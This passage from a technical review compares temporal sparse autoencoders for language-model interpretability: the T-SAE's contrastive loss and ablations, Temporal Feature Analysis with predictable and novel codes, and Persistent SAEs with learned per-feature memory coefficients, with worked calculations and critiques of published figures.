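Contrastive losses usually divide each similarity by a temperature $\tau$ before exponentiating, and a small $\tau$ magnifies the differences between similarities. The T-SAE formula has no temperature, and the accompanying list of training settings doesn't include one. Bhalla and colleagues have released their code, and if it rescales the similarities, the following figures would change.

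SAE feature strengths are never negative, so the cosine similarity of two codes lies between 0 and 1. At best, then, true neighbours have similarity 1 and all other pairs have similarity 0. Each row then costs

$$-\log\frac{e}{e+N-1} = \log(N-1+e) - 1$$

For large $N$, this is almost exactly $\log N - 1$, while a constant code gives a loss of $\log N$. Perfect agreement between neighbours, with perfect separation from everything else, therefore lowers each row's loss by only about 1 nat, the unit of natural logarithms. With 1,000 pairs, the loss falls from 6.91 to 5.91. Batches of this size are realistic, since Luo and colleagues used about 2,048 activations per step when they retrained the T-SAE. With a temperature of 0.1, the same perfect codes would reduce the loss to 0.04.

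The high remaining loss isn't a problem in itself, because training depends on how the loss changes, not on its level. Even at perfect agreement, raising the similarity of true neighbours would still reduce a row's loss at a rate of nearly 1, so the pull towards agreement is steady.

What the loss lacks without a temperature is selectivity among the negatives. The pressure to separate two unrelated tokens is proportional to $e^{s_{ij}}$. A confusable pair with similarity 0.9 gets only about 2.2 times as much pressure as an easily distinguished pair with similarity 0.1. With a temperature of 0.1, it would get about 3,000 times as much. When most unrelated tokens have similarities near 0, the cost of a row is roughly

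$$\log N - s_{ii} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_{ij}$$

The T-SAE is then trained to raise the similarity between neighbouring tokens and lower the average similarity between all tokens in the batch. Bhalla and colleagues derive such a linear loss in an appendix and suggest it for future work because it may suit non-negative codes better and train faster. By the arithmetic above, their existing loss is already close to it.

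The weight of the contrastive loss relative to reconstruction depends on the batch size and the scale of the activations as well as on $\alpha$. Batch size matters because the published formula sums the reconstruction errors over the batch but averages the contrastive loss. Another group that sets $\alpha$ to 1 may therefore be training with a much stronger or weaker temporal prior.

### Later versions of the loss

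Other researchers have retrained the T-SAE or adapted it with different losses. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained one on Qwen3.5-9B-Base as a baseline for their own method. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses T-SAEs to follow reasoning features while a model learns from problems with checkable answers. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the idea to video, where the neighbours are the same image patch in consecutive frames.

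| Version | Features compared | Temperature | Matching directions | Weight of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{high}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhalla and colleagues | high-level 20% | none in the formula | both, added | 1 and 1 |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | high-level group | none in the formula | current to previous only | 1 and 1 |
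| Wang and colleagues | high-level 20% | 0.1 | both, averaged | 0.4 and 0.1 |
| Dokme and Vishwanath | whole code | 0.1 | one | 1 and 0.1 (with a high-level group) |

Luo and colleagues weighted the losses 0.8 and 0.2 in their retraining. A lower weight on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{high}}$ makes capturing details of single words less important in training the high-level group, and agreement between adjacent tokens relatively more important.

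In Dokme and Vishwanath's video experiments, the effect of the contrastive loss depended heavily on how it was set up. They measured how well each feature's strength correlated between consecutive frames. On the image model DINOv2, the average correlation was 0.435 for the original activations and 0.277 for a standard SAE. Adding the contrastive loss raised the SAE's average only to 0.299, but a heavier weight on the loss, combined with a high-level group of features, raised it to 0.462, above that of the original activations. Across 29 configurations, a heavier weight and a different temperature each made features more stable over time but reconstruction less accurate. The loss is nearly the same as the one used for text, but the numbers don't carry over because video frames are not tokens.

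The versions also choose negatives differently, and some choices can undermine the purpose of the loss. In a shuffled batch, nearly all the negatives come from other texts. Dokme and Vishwanath also take negatives from the same clip. Wang and colleagues build their batches from passages of 32 to 512 tokens and use all the other adjacent pairs in the batch as negatives, including those from the same passage. Their loss therefore pushes apart the high-level codes of tokens that share a topic.

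A rough calculation shows the size of this effect. This T-SAE's training batches hold about 32,000 tokens, and the passages average about 200 tokens. Under the assumption of temporal consistency, an ideal high-level code would be constant within each passage and completely different between passages. With such a code, the loss for each row would still be about 5.3 nats, compared with 10.4 for a code that is the same everywhere. At a temperature of 0.1, nearly all of the remaining 5.3 nats comes from negatives in the same passage, and the SAE can reduce it only by making the code vary within the passage. Results for this T-SAE are therefore weaker evidence about the original design.

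### Ablations on Pythia-160M

Bhalla and colleagues tested four changes to the T-SAE on Pythia-160M. They trained probes on five features at a time, using exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The probes predicted each token's semantic label (the subject of its question), context label (the particular question it came from) and syntactic label (its part of speech). The table gives the difference from the normal T-SAE.

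| Change | Semantics | Context | Syntax | FVE | Share of features ever active | Smoothness score, high-level group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-difference penalty instead of the contrastive loss | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Partner from up to 24 tokens back | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| 50:50 split | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
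| 10:90 split | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

Each entry is a single difference without an error estimate. Chanin's noise threshold of 0.035 for one-feature probes does not apply directly to five-feature probes on another model, but it suggests that differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are too small to count as evidence.

The squared-difference penalty, $\alpha\lVert z_t - z_{t-1}\rVert_2^2$, keeps the reward for agreement but removes the contrastive loss's negatives. Semantic and context accuracy both fell, which suggests that local agreement is not enough and that the useful features come from contrast with other texts. This explanation fits the drop in context accuracy especially well, because a probe needs features that distinguish one text from others to identify which question a token came from, and the contrastive loss trains the high-level group to learn almost exactly those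 features.

The smoothness score complicates this reading. Lower scores are smoother, and the normal T-SAE's high-level group scores 0.09 on Pythia-160M. Replacing the contrastive loss with the penalty raises the score by 0.07 to 0.16, making it rougher than the 0.12 of the Matryoshka SAE's inner dictionary, which has no temporal term. A penalty on changes between neighbours should make the features smoother. Squared differences depend on the scale of the feature strengths, so this penalty may need a different weight from the contrastive loss, and Bhalla and colleagues report no search for one. The ablation may therefore compare the contrastive loss with a poorly tuned penalty. Keeping the cosine similarity and removing only the negatives would be a more direct test.

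Drawing the partner from further back made the context probe much better, made the syntax probe much worse, and left semantic accuracy about the same. The benefit therefore does not depend on the tokens being adjacent. Neighbouring tokens share short-lived information, such as membership of the same phrase. A partner a dozen tokens away shares less of it, so the high-level group has to rely on information that characterises the whole text. The more distant pairs also cross a change of topic about twelve times as often as adjacent pairs, but semantic accuracy shows no clear sign of harm, at least on exam questions that each keep to one subject.

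Enlarging the high-level group to half the dictionary had nearly the same effect as using the more distant partner. With more features under the contrastive loss, the T-SAE captured more about the text and less about the individual word. Shrinking the group from 20% to 10% of the dictionary changed the probe results by no more than 0.01, although the share of features ever active fell by 0.07. The 20% figure does not seem critical, but a researcher who wants grammatical features has reason to keep the group small.

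### Memory and the single split

Bhalla and colleagues name two limitations of their method. Each batch must include the previous token's activation for every token, so batches must be smaller to fit in the same memory. A smaller batch also has fewer negatives, which makes the estimate of the average similarity between unrelated tokens noisier.

The other limitation is that they divided the features only once, into two groups. They propose levels for the book, paragraph, sentence and token. Earlier work on sparse coding found that several scales can separate layered signals better, but each further division would require more memory and computation.

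Luo and colleagues object to dividing features in advance, because the experimenter then decides which ones should carry information across tokens. In a T-SAE, the experimenter fixes the size of the high-level group, while training determines which concepts fill it. But training rewards agreement between adjacent tokens in the same way for every feature in the group, whether its concept lasts for a sentence or a whole document. Luo and colleagues found that persistence varied widely between features in standard SAEs, which fits a range of timescales better than two.

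## How can an activation be split into what the context predicts and what the token adds?

The T-SAE uses neighbouring tokens only during training, whereas Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA) also uses earlier tokens when it encodes a text. Lubana and colleagues designed TFA after measuring how much activations have in common with earlier ones. It splits each activation into a predictable component, built from the activations at earlier positions, and a novel component, which represents the rest. Only the novel component has to be sparse.

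The split follows a common assumption in computational neuroscience that, in signals such as speech or video, recent history accounts for a slow, dense part and each new moment adds a fast, sparse part.

Lubana and colleagues called the method Temporal Feature Analysis in their preprint, then published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 as "Temporal SAE". Bhalla and colleagues' quite different method has the same name.

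### From one activation to two codes

TFA uses the same dictionary $D$, with one column per feature, for both components:

$$x_t \approx D f_t^{\text{pred}} + D f_t^{\text{nov}}$$

It first gives every activation a preliminary code by comparing the activation with each direction in the dictionary and setting negative results to zero:

$$u_s = \text{ReLU}(D^{\top}x_s)$$

The next step is attention, the operation that language models themselves use to move information between tokens. TFA computes a query from the current token's preliminary code, and a key and a value from the code of each earlier token. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the corresponding value receives. In the usual form of attention, this is

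$$a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t^{\top}k_s / c)}{\sum_{r<t}\exp(q_t^{\top}k_r / c)}, \qquad f_t^{\text{pred}} = \sum_{s<t} a_{ts}\,v_s$$

where $q_t$ is the query, $k_s$ and $v_s$ are the key and value of token $s$, and $c$ is a scaling constant. The weights $a_{ts}$ are positive and sum to 1. Nothing in this step limits the number of active features, so the predictable code is dense.

TFA then subtracts the predictable component from the activation and encodes the remainder as a standard SAE would:

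$$f_t^{\text{nov}} = \sigma\left(D^{\top}(x_t - D f_t^{\text{pred}})\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the TopK or BatchTopK selection. Training adjusts the dictionary and the attention step together to reduce a joint loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t - D(f_t^{\text{pred}} + f_t^{\text{nov}})\rVert_2^2 + \lambda R(f_t^{\text{nov}})$$

The term $R$ is a sparsity penalty, which TopK and BatchTopK replace with a limit on active features. Either way, sparsity applies only to the novel code, so a feature that stays active through a long passage doesn't count toward the penalty or limit if attention can supply it from earlier tokens. This addresses nostalgebraist's complaint that a standard SAE counts such a feature again at every token.

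Lubana and colleagues trained TFA on a billion activations from the Pile, taken from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, counting from zero. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 15. (The preprint also gives layer 15 for Gemma in one place, but the ICLR version gives layer 12.)

The attention step makes TFA much larger than a standard SAE. Luo and colleagues report that it adds about a billion parameters when TFA has 16,384 features. Four 16,384-by-16,384 matrices, for the queries, keys, values and output, would contain 1.07 billion parameters, while the dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has only about 38 million. Many of the added parameters may be unnecessary, since TFA reconstructed activations about as well when Lubana and colleagues reduced the dimensions of the query, key and value matrices.

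### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the dictionary has two directions, (1, 0) for cookery and (0, 1) for law. The context is two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the third token has activation (2.5, 1). To keep the arithmetic simple, let the preliminary codes be the queries, keys and values, with $c$ = 3.

The query matches the first token with a score of 2.5 × 3 / 3 = 2.5, and the second with a score of 1 × 3 / 3 = 1. These scores give weights of 0.82 and 0.18, so the predictable component is

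$$0.82 \times (3, 0) + 0.18 \times (0, 3) \approx (2.45,\ 0.55)$$

The remainder is (0.05, 0.45). If the novel code is limited to one feature, it uses the "law" feature at strength 0.45. The full reconstruction is then (2.45, 1.00), with a squared error of about 0.002.

A standard SAE limited to one feature would reconstruct this activation as (2.5, 0), with a squared error of 1. TFA has a lower error because its predictable code uses both features and doesn't count towards the limit.

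### A reconstruction from earlier material

TFA's predictable component depends on the current token as well as the earlier ones, because the query comes from $x_t$. It is therefore not a forecast made before the current token is known, although the word "predictable" suggests one. In the example, changing the third activation to (1, 2.5) while keeping the two earlier tokens the same would swap the weights and change the predictable component to (0.55, 2.45).

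The predictable component is better described as the part of the current activation that attention can rebuild from earlier tokens. If "Paris" occurs twice in an article, attention can give the first occurrence a high weight when TFA encodes the second. Much of the part of the activation that is specific to "Paris" could then count as predictable, even if nobody could have guessed that the word would come next.

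The projection test that motivated TFA also used $x_t$ to choose its weights, but it could fit a separate positive or negative weight to each earlier activation. Attention computes only positive weights, using a learned matching rule, which limits how much of $x_t$ can pass through the query.

A "prediction only" baseline gives some idea of this limit. Lubana and colleagues removed the novel code and trained the attention step to reconstruct activations on its own. On stories, web text and computer code, it explained 29% to 40% of the variance, compared with 73% to 79% for the full TFA. The baseline should have done much better if the query allowed the attention step to copy the current activation. The preprint similarly uses the baseline as evidence that TFA's results are not simply due to the power of its attention step.

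The baseline doesn't measure how well earlier tokens alone can predict an activation. Lubana and colleagues describe its task as predicting the next token's activation, but in their equations the query comes from the activation that the baseline has to reconstruct. Taking the query from the previous token instead would make the task a real prediction, and the drop in variance explained would show how much the current activation had contributed through the query.

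### The remaining independence assumption

A standard SAE's penalty corresponds to a prior in which codes are independent over time. TFA moves this assumption from the whole code to the novel part. If $f_t$ is the sum of the two codes, the prior becomes

$$P(f_1,\dots,f_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T}\exp\left(-\lambda R(f_t - f_t^{\text{pred}})\right)$$

The most plausible code has no active features under a standard SAE's prior, whereas under TFA's prior it is the code that attention builds from the context. Departures from that code should be few. Whole codes can therefore be strongly correlated across tokens even though the departures are independent and follow the same distribution at every token.

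Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the independence of the novel codes is an assumption that may not hold. New information often comes in clusters. When a story introduces a character, the next several tokens may all add details, so a large novel component at one token would make another likely at the next. As with a standard SAE, the loss does not reward such regularities.

The Bayesian interpretation is also less exact than it was for a standard SAE, because $f_t^{\text{pred}}$, and therefore the prior, depends on $x_t$ through the query.

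### Most of the length, little of the variance

To see how the trained TFA splits activations between its components, Lubana and colleagues measured each component's share of the reconstruction's norm (its length) and how much variance each component explained alone.

| Text | Norm, predictable | Norm, novel | Variance explained, predictable | Variance explained, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 76.2% | 23.5% | 0.11 | 0.64 |
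| Web text | 80.5% | 19.5% | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Computer code | 74.2% | 26.0% | 0.14 | 0.65 |

The predictable component accounts for about three quarters or more of the norm but explains much less of the variance than the novel component does. Both can be true because norm measures distance from zero and variance measures distance from the average.

Suppose the activations in a text alternate between (10, 1) and (10, −1). If the predictable component is (10, 0) at every token, it makes up 99% of the squared length but explains none of the variance, because it never changes. The novel component, (0, 1) or (0, −1), makes up the other 1% and explains all the variance.

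Lubana and colleagues give a similar explanation, in which a slowly changing signal dominates measures of overall size while a fast one dominates measures of change. This can be roughly checked using their scores for the full TFA. On web text, its error is 13.9% of the activations' squared length but 21% of their variance. If both figures are totals over the same tokens, variance makes up about two thirds of the squared length and the average activation makes up the rest. The same calculation for stories puts the average's share at about half.

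An average of that size explains only part of the gap, since the predictable component has about 75% to 80% of the norm. Some of the rest may come from how the scores were averaged. If each entry of the activation counts equally towards variance explained, a component concentrated in a few very large entries can have a high norm and still score low.

The paper also reports a normalised error for each component alone, about 0.5 for the predictable one and about 4 for the novel one. Lubana and colleagues take this as evidence that the predictable component contributes most to accurate reconstruction. Normalised error is normally the squared error divided by the squared length of the activation, so a reconstruction of all zeros would score 1. A score above 4 would then require the novel component to be longer than the activation itself, which doesn't fit its small share of the norm. The figures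 fit much better if each error is divided by the squared length of the component, which gives roughly 3.4 to 4.8 for the novel component and 0.4 to 0.6 for the predictable one. In that case, the errors mostly reflect how the norm is divided between the components and are not separate evidence.

In the projection test, earlier activations accounted for up to 80% of the variance. The comparable figure for the predictable component is the share of variance it explains, which is 0.11 to 0.17. Lubana and colleagues also note that the component's share of the norm, about 80%, is in line with the projection test, but a share of norm and a share of variance are different quantities.

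That is also less than half of the variance that the prediction-only baseline explained on each kind of text. Attention can therefore capture more of the variance than it does in the full TFA, where the novel code captures much of what attention could have. "Novel" content is whatever the novel code represents after joint training, and some of it could have come from the context.

The predictable and novel components seem to capture different content. The errors left by using each one alone are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.02. Subtraction doesn't guarantee this, since the two components in the cookery and law example have a cosine similarity of 0.22.

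### A dense code with few directions

Both codes can use the whole dictionary, but after training each mostly uses its own set of features. In the Gemma-2-2B TFA, Lubana and colleagues found that about 2,000 features were used mainly in the predictable code and about 8,000 mainly in the novel code. Only about 10% of the non-zero strengths in the two codes belonged to features used mainly in the other code.

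A code's effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which it varies. It was 20 to 30 for the predictable code and 390 to 410 for the novel code. The predictable code's effective rank was about a hundredth of its number of active features, so large groups of features must rise and fall together.

This makes the predictable code hard to interpret one feature at a time, as researchers usually do with an SAE. A list of its active features would be very long, and the strength of any one feature would mean little apart from the others. Lubana and colleagues therefore mostly compare the whole code between tokens, as in their experiments on stories and ambiguous sentences (see the section on events and sentence structure). The novel code is sparse, so the usual methods for describing single features still apply to it.

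Luo and colleagues argue that TFA, like the T-SAE, imposes its temporal structure in advance. TFA's designers did decide to have two components and to let only one draw on the context, but they didn't choose which features in the dictionary each component would use, or how many. In preliminary experiments, giving each component its own dictionary from the start led to nearly the same effective ranks and a slightly lower loss.

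### Competition during training

The joint loss depends on how well the two components together reconstruct the activation, and doesn't specify how much each should contribute. In the cookery and law example, if the novel code could use two features, it could reconstruct (2.5, 1) perfectly while the predictable code stayed at zero. Without the limit on active features, training wouldn't push TFA to use the context.

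Lubana and colleagues describe how the split between the two components changes during training on Gemma-2-2B. At first the novel component contributes most of the reconstruction, because reconstructing an activation directly is easier than building it from earlier ones. As the dictionary improves, the attention step becomes more useful, and after an unstable period the predictable component contributes most. The novel component's share then keeps shrinking, until the predictable component alone reconstructs activations with low error and the novel component alone does so with very high error.

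The total loss falls smoothly throughout, so these changes don't show up in it. Anyone training a TFA needs to track the two components separately to know whether the split has worked.

TFA training sometimes fails at a late stage, when the novel component suddenly takes over and the predictable component becomes useless. TFA is then little more than a standard SAE. This was rare on Gemma but frequent on Llama, where training became stable after Lubana and colleagues replaced TopK with BatchTopK for the novel code.

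One possible reason is that BatchTopK lets the number of novel features vary between tokens. A token that repeats earlier material leaves a smaller remainder than one that changes the subject, so the two need different numbers of features. Lubana and colleagues did not test this explanation. Whatever the reason, the success of the split can depend on a detail of the sparsity rule as well as on the structure of the activations.

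### A different result at layer 26

Most of the experiments used layers about halfway through the models. When Lubana and colleagues trained TFA at layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 81% of the way through, the novel component, not the predictable one, eventually explained most of the signal.

They attribute this to the language model rather than to a fault in TFA. Late layers have to turn information from the context into a next-token prediction, so the model may discard context that could interfere. In support, they cite earlier studies in which a network's layers fell into blocks with similar activations. If they are right, the independence assumption of per-token SAEs may suit late layers but not early or middle ones.

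The evidence for this is weak. It comes from one late layer of one model, and TFA was not trained on early layers. The novel component also dominated in failed training runs at Llama's middle layer, where changing the sparsity rule fixed the problem. The same result at layer 26 could therefore be another training failure.

The prediction-only baseline could help separate the two explanations, because it has no novel component to compete with. If late activations depend less on their context, the baseline should explain less variance at layer 26 than at layer 15. If it explains about as much at both layers, competition during training is the more likely cause. The projection test could provide a similar check without training.

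### A two-part loss

To prevent one component from dominating, Lubana and colleagues suggest a loss modelled on the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity such as an aircraft's position. The filter predicts the next value from its current estimate, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. Its prediction uses only the latest estimate, whereas TFA uses the whole preceding context.

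In the proposed loss, one term would train the predictable component to reconstruct the activation by itself, and another would train the novel component to reconstruct only the remainder. In this section's notation, leaving out the sparsity penalty, it is

$$\lVert x_t - D f_t^{\text{pred}}\rVert_2^2 + \lVert (x_t - D f_t^{\text{pred}}) - D f_t^{\text{nov}}\rVert_2^2$$

The second term equals the reconstruction error in the existing loss, so only the first term is new. It resembles the T-SAE's requirement that its high-level features reconstruct the activation on their own. If the novel component did almost all the reconstruction, the first term would be large, even if the predictable and novel components together reconstructed the activation well. Training could also treat the remainder in the second term as a fixed target, so that errors in the novel code would not alter the predictable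 code.

The preprint proposes this loss for future work and reports no results with it. The loss would probably raise the share of variance that the predictable component explains, perhaps towards the prediction-only baseline's 0.29 to 0.40. But it would also strengthen the incentive to pass information about the current token through the query. Taking the query from the previous token would prevent this, making the predictable component a forecast made without information from the current token.

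## Can each feature learn how long it lasts?

The T-SAE and TFA fix in advance which part of the code carries information across tokens. In the Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues, each feature instead has its own memory, and training sets how fast that memory fades. Its loss measures reconstruction and has no term that rewards features that change slowly.

### A separate memory for each feature

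The encoder is the same as in a BatchTopK SAE and processes one activation at a time. For feature $j$ at token $t$, it produces a new strength $a_{t,j}$, which is zero at most tokens. A standard SAE would pass this strength straight to the decoder. The Persistent SAE first blends it into a running state $h_{t,j}$, and the decoder reads the state:

$$h_{t,j} = \lambda_j\,h_{t-1,j} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_{t,j}, \qquad \hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}\,h_t + b_{\text{dec}}$$

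The persistence coefficient $\lambda_j$ starts at 0.5 and can take any value between 0 and 0.999 during training. At 0, the state equals the new strength, as in a standard SAE. The closer the coefficient is to 1, the more of the old state carries over to the next token.

The factor $1-\lambda_j$ makes the state a weighted average of the feature's strengths so far, with more weight on recent tokens. If a feature has strength 10 at every token, its state approaches 10 regardless of its coefficient $\lambda_j$. Without the factor, the state of a feature with a coefficient of 0.918 would approach 122.

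The limit of about 20 active features per token applies only to the new strengths, so a topic feature counts toward it when it activates but not at later tokens where only its state remains. This also answers nostalgebraist's complaint about counting the same feature again and again. In the trained SAEs, about 22 features per token had a new strength above zero, but about 476 had a non-zero state on Pythia-160M and about 560 on Gemma-2-2B. Most of these states are small values left over from earlier tokens. A later section compares the methods when every decoder reads the same number of features.

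Luo and colleagues trained on runs of 256 consecutive tokens instead of shuffled single tokens because each state depends on the previous one. When a feature activates in isolation, a higher coefficient makes its state weaker at that token and stronger at later ones. Training raises the coefficient only if this improves the later reconstructions more than it worsens the one at the activating token.

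Mozer's 1991 paper *Induction of Multiscale Temporal Structure* used the same kind of recurrence to give the hidden units of a small recurrent network different time constants. The network predicted the next note in artificial melodies. With five slow units among its 35, accuracy rose from 58% to 76% on the predictions that depended on the melody's overall structure. But Mozer chose the time constants by hand. Learning them by gradient descent worked poorly, apparently because training got stuck at values that no small change could improve.

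### One activation, token by token

Suppose a feature has strength 10 at one token and zero afterwards. The table shows how its state changes from token to token for three coefficients. The first belongs to a cosmology feature on Gemma-2-2B, the second to a Pythia-160M feature for ethnic diversity and discrimination, and the third is close to the median on Pythia-160M.

| Tokens since activation | $\lambda$ = 0.918 | $\lambda$ = 0.703 | $\lambda$ = 0.13 |
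|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 2.97 | 8.70 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2.09 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.47 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The slowest feature also starts weakest, because only 8.2% of its new strength enters the state. With a strength of 10 at eight tokens in a row, its state would reach only 5.0. A high coefficient therefore both delays and prolongs a feature's response, although the encoder can compensate by learning to produce larger strengths for slow features.

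The half-life is the number of tokens after which half of the state remains:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \lambda_j}$$

| Coefficient | Where it occurs | Half-life in tokens | Tokens until a tenth remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | upper limit | 693 | 2,301 |
| 0.918 | cosmology feature, Gemma-2-2B | 8.1 | 27 |
| 0.703 | discrimination feature, Pythia-160M | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 0.445 | 95th percentile, Pythia-160M | 0.86 | 2.8 |
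| 0.13 | near the median, Pythia-160M | 0.34 | 1.1 |

On Pythia-160M, at least 95% of the features have a half-life below one token, which means that less than half of their state remains at the next token.

### What a long timescale means

Eight tokens is about half a sentence, whereas a topic can last for pages. In their study of prompt injection, Luo and colleagues follow a signal in the slow features for up to 350 tokens. Over 350 tokens, a feature with a coefficient of 0.918 would retain less than a trillionth of its original state. It would need a coefficient of 0.998 to retain half.

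Repeated activation can make the signal last longer. If the cosmology feature activates with strength 10 at every eighth token, its state settles into a cycle between about 0.9 and 1.7, which stays above the 0.82 that a single activation produces. The signal lasts as long as these activations continue, so the Persistent SAE's memory only has to cover the tokens between them. The feature may keep activating because the text mentions cosmology again, or because the language model's own activations still contain the topic.

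The smoothness scores (lower is smoother) support this account. The new strengths of the slowest 1% of features scored 0.21 on Pythia-160M and 0.26 on Gemma-2-2B, close to the 0.22 and 0.20 of the fastest half. The states of the same slow features scored 0.05 and 0.03. So slow features switch on and off about as abruptly as fast ones, and the recurrence smooths them by averaging. A feature's coefficient is therefore better read as the width of that average than as how long a concept lasts.

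### Many fast features and a few slow ones

On Pythia-160M, the median coefficient is about 0.13, and the middle 90% of features lie between roughly 0.03 and 0.46. No natural gap separates fast features from slow ones, so researchers comparing the two groups have to choose a cut-off. Luo and colleagues mostly call the top 1% slow (164 features) and the bottom 50% fast.

The few slow features matter more than their number suggests. Luo and colleagues found that about 50% of the state's total comes from the previous token on Pythia-160M, and 65% to 70% on Gemma-2-2B. If the total stays roughly steady, this share is the average coefficient, with each feature weighted by the size of its state. For the average to reach 0.5 on Pythia, slow features must hold a far larger share of the state than of the dictionary. For example, if slow features averaged 0.7 and the others 0.2, the slow ones would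 have to hold 60% of the state.

*Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (Mahto, Turek and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to expect a skewed distribution of timescales. An LSTM is an older kind of language model that carries context forward in units whose memory decays exponentially. The statistical dependence between words falls more slowly with distance, as a power law. No single exponential can match a power law, but the right mixture of many short timescales and a few long ones can. The timescales in an LSTM trained on news text came close to the predicted mixture. When the training text kept only the original's word-pair statistics, a single timescale fitted better.

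The same mismatch affects individual features in a Persistent SAE. Luo and colleagues found that persistence along feature directions in natural text falls with lag $\tau$ roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$. A coefficient of 0.80 would match the drop from lag 1 to lag 2, but the drop from lag 1 to lag 64 would require 0.98. One feature can't approximate the whole curve, though a group of features with different coefficients could.

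Nearly all the learned coefficients are lower than either value. One likely reason is that an LSTM has to carry information about earlier words in its state, whereas a Persistent SAE receives activations that already reflect those words. The SAE's state is useful only for what the encoder misses at the current token. The earlier context-correction experiment gave a similar result, with fitted weights on the previous token's code averaging less than 0.1.

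### Do the coefficients depend on the training set-up?

Mozer had difficulty with local optima, so the learned coefficients might depend on their starting values. Luo and colleagues retrained the Pythia-160M SAE with all coefficients starting at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and with two random initialization schemes. The final medians were between 0.134 and 0.142, and the spreads were similar. Across the dictionary as a whole, the coefficients evidently don't stay near their starting values.

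This test compares distributions, not individual features. The cosmology feature could have a coefficient of 0.9 in one run and 0.3 in another without changing the overall distribution, if other features moved the opposite way. A stronger test would match features between runs by their directions and check whether their coefficients agree.

The length of the training sequences also made little difference. The median coefficient rose from 0.122 with 32-token sequences to 0.151 with 512-token sequences, and the 95th percentile rose from 0.394 to 0.502. This is unsurprising for most features, because their memory fades within a few tokens and fits easily into a sequence of 32. Sequence length is more likely to matter for the slowest 1%, which these percentiles do not describe.

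Luo and colleagues tested whether features need individual coefficients by dividing the dictionary into equal groups, with one shared coefficient per group. When all 16,384 features shared a single coefficient, it settled at about 0.04 in training, which is almost no memory. With ten or more groups, the median coefficient stayed near 0.13, but high coefficients appeared only as the groups became small. The 95th percentile was 0.18 with 100 groups and 0.44 with individual coefficients. The groups followed the arbitrary numbering of the features, so a large group mixed features that would benefit from memory with many that would not.

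Individual coefficients also agreed better with the persistence measured along each feature's direction, averaged over lags from 1 to 512 tokens. Features with higher coefficients had higher median persistence, and the relationship became clearer as the groups shrank. This is good evidence that the coefficients rank features by persistence. They don't estimate how long features last, because the measured persistence extends over hundreds of tokens and the learned half-lives do not.

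Another experiment added memory to a finished BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B while keeping its encoder unchanged. With a memory coefficient of 0.9 for every feature, FVE fell from 0.73 to 0.25, and refitting the decoder raised it to 0.33. When each feature learned its own coefficient, FVE stayed at 0.73. A long memory evidently harms most features, and training can identify which ones.

### Larger models have slower features

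Luo and colleagues also trained Persistent SAEs on ten language models: seven Pythia models, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. The median coefficient generally rose with model size, with a rank correlation of 0.93. It was 0.125 in Pythia-160M and 0.338 in Pythia-12B, while the 95th percentile rose from 0.445 to 0.622. Even in Pythia-12B, half-lives were short, at 0.64 tokens for the median feature and about 1.5 tokens at the 95th percentile.

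Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more capacity to track long contexts, but they don't test this. The SAEs' fixed size and budget could also explain the trend. Every SAE had 16,384 features and a budget of 20 new activations per token, although the larger models have much larger activations to reconstruct. A tighter budget makes it more useful to keep old features in the state, where they don't count toward the budget. Varying the budget on a single language model would show how much of the trend it can explain.

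### Nouns, punctuation and conjunctions

Luo and colleagues sorted the features into five equal groups by coefficient. For each group, they divided the share of activations that fell on each kind of token by that kind's share of all tokens. If punctuation made up 12% of the tokens and 18% of a group's activations fell on it, the score would be 1.5. Fast features activated disproportionately on nouns, and slow features on punctuation and conjunctions, which often mark the boundaries and links between parts of a text.

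The published examples show a different contrast, with fast features responding to particular strings and slow features to subjects. Fast features on Pythia-160M include ones for "white", for the phrase "U.S. Pat. No." and for database commands that create tables. A fast feature on Gemma-2-2B responds to "In" at the start of sentences, much like the features Bhalla and colleagues criticized in standard SAEs. Slow features respond to population studies of cancer, high-performance cars, separatist conflict or self-acceptance.

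The examples of slow features are a selection with accurate descriptions, so they may not be typical of the slowest fifth, which contains over 3,000 features. This could explain why many of their highlighted words are nouns, such as "Banach space" and "colorectal cancer", despite the preference for punctuation. On Pythia-160M, at least three quarters of the slowest fifth have half-lives below one token. Luo and colleagues label all five slow Pythia examples as being in the top 1%, but three have coefficients of 0.37 to 0.38, below the 95th percentile. An earlier version of the paper put the examples in the top 10%, which fits the distribution better.

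Other research suggests why punctuation might activate slow features. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from the activations at a single token. Across several model families, determiners and punctuation were the easiest tokens to reconstruct from, and nouns were among the hardest. A comma has little meaning of its own, so its activation may have more room for information about the context. That would make a feature that tracks the context easiest to detect there.

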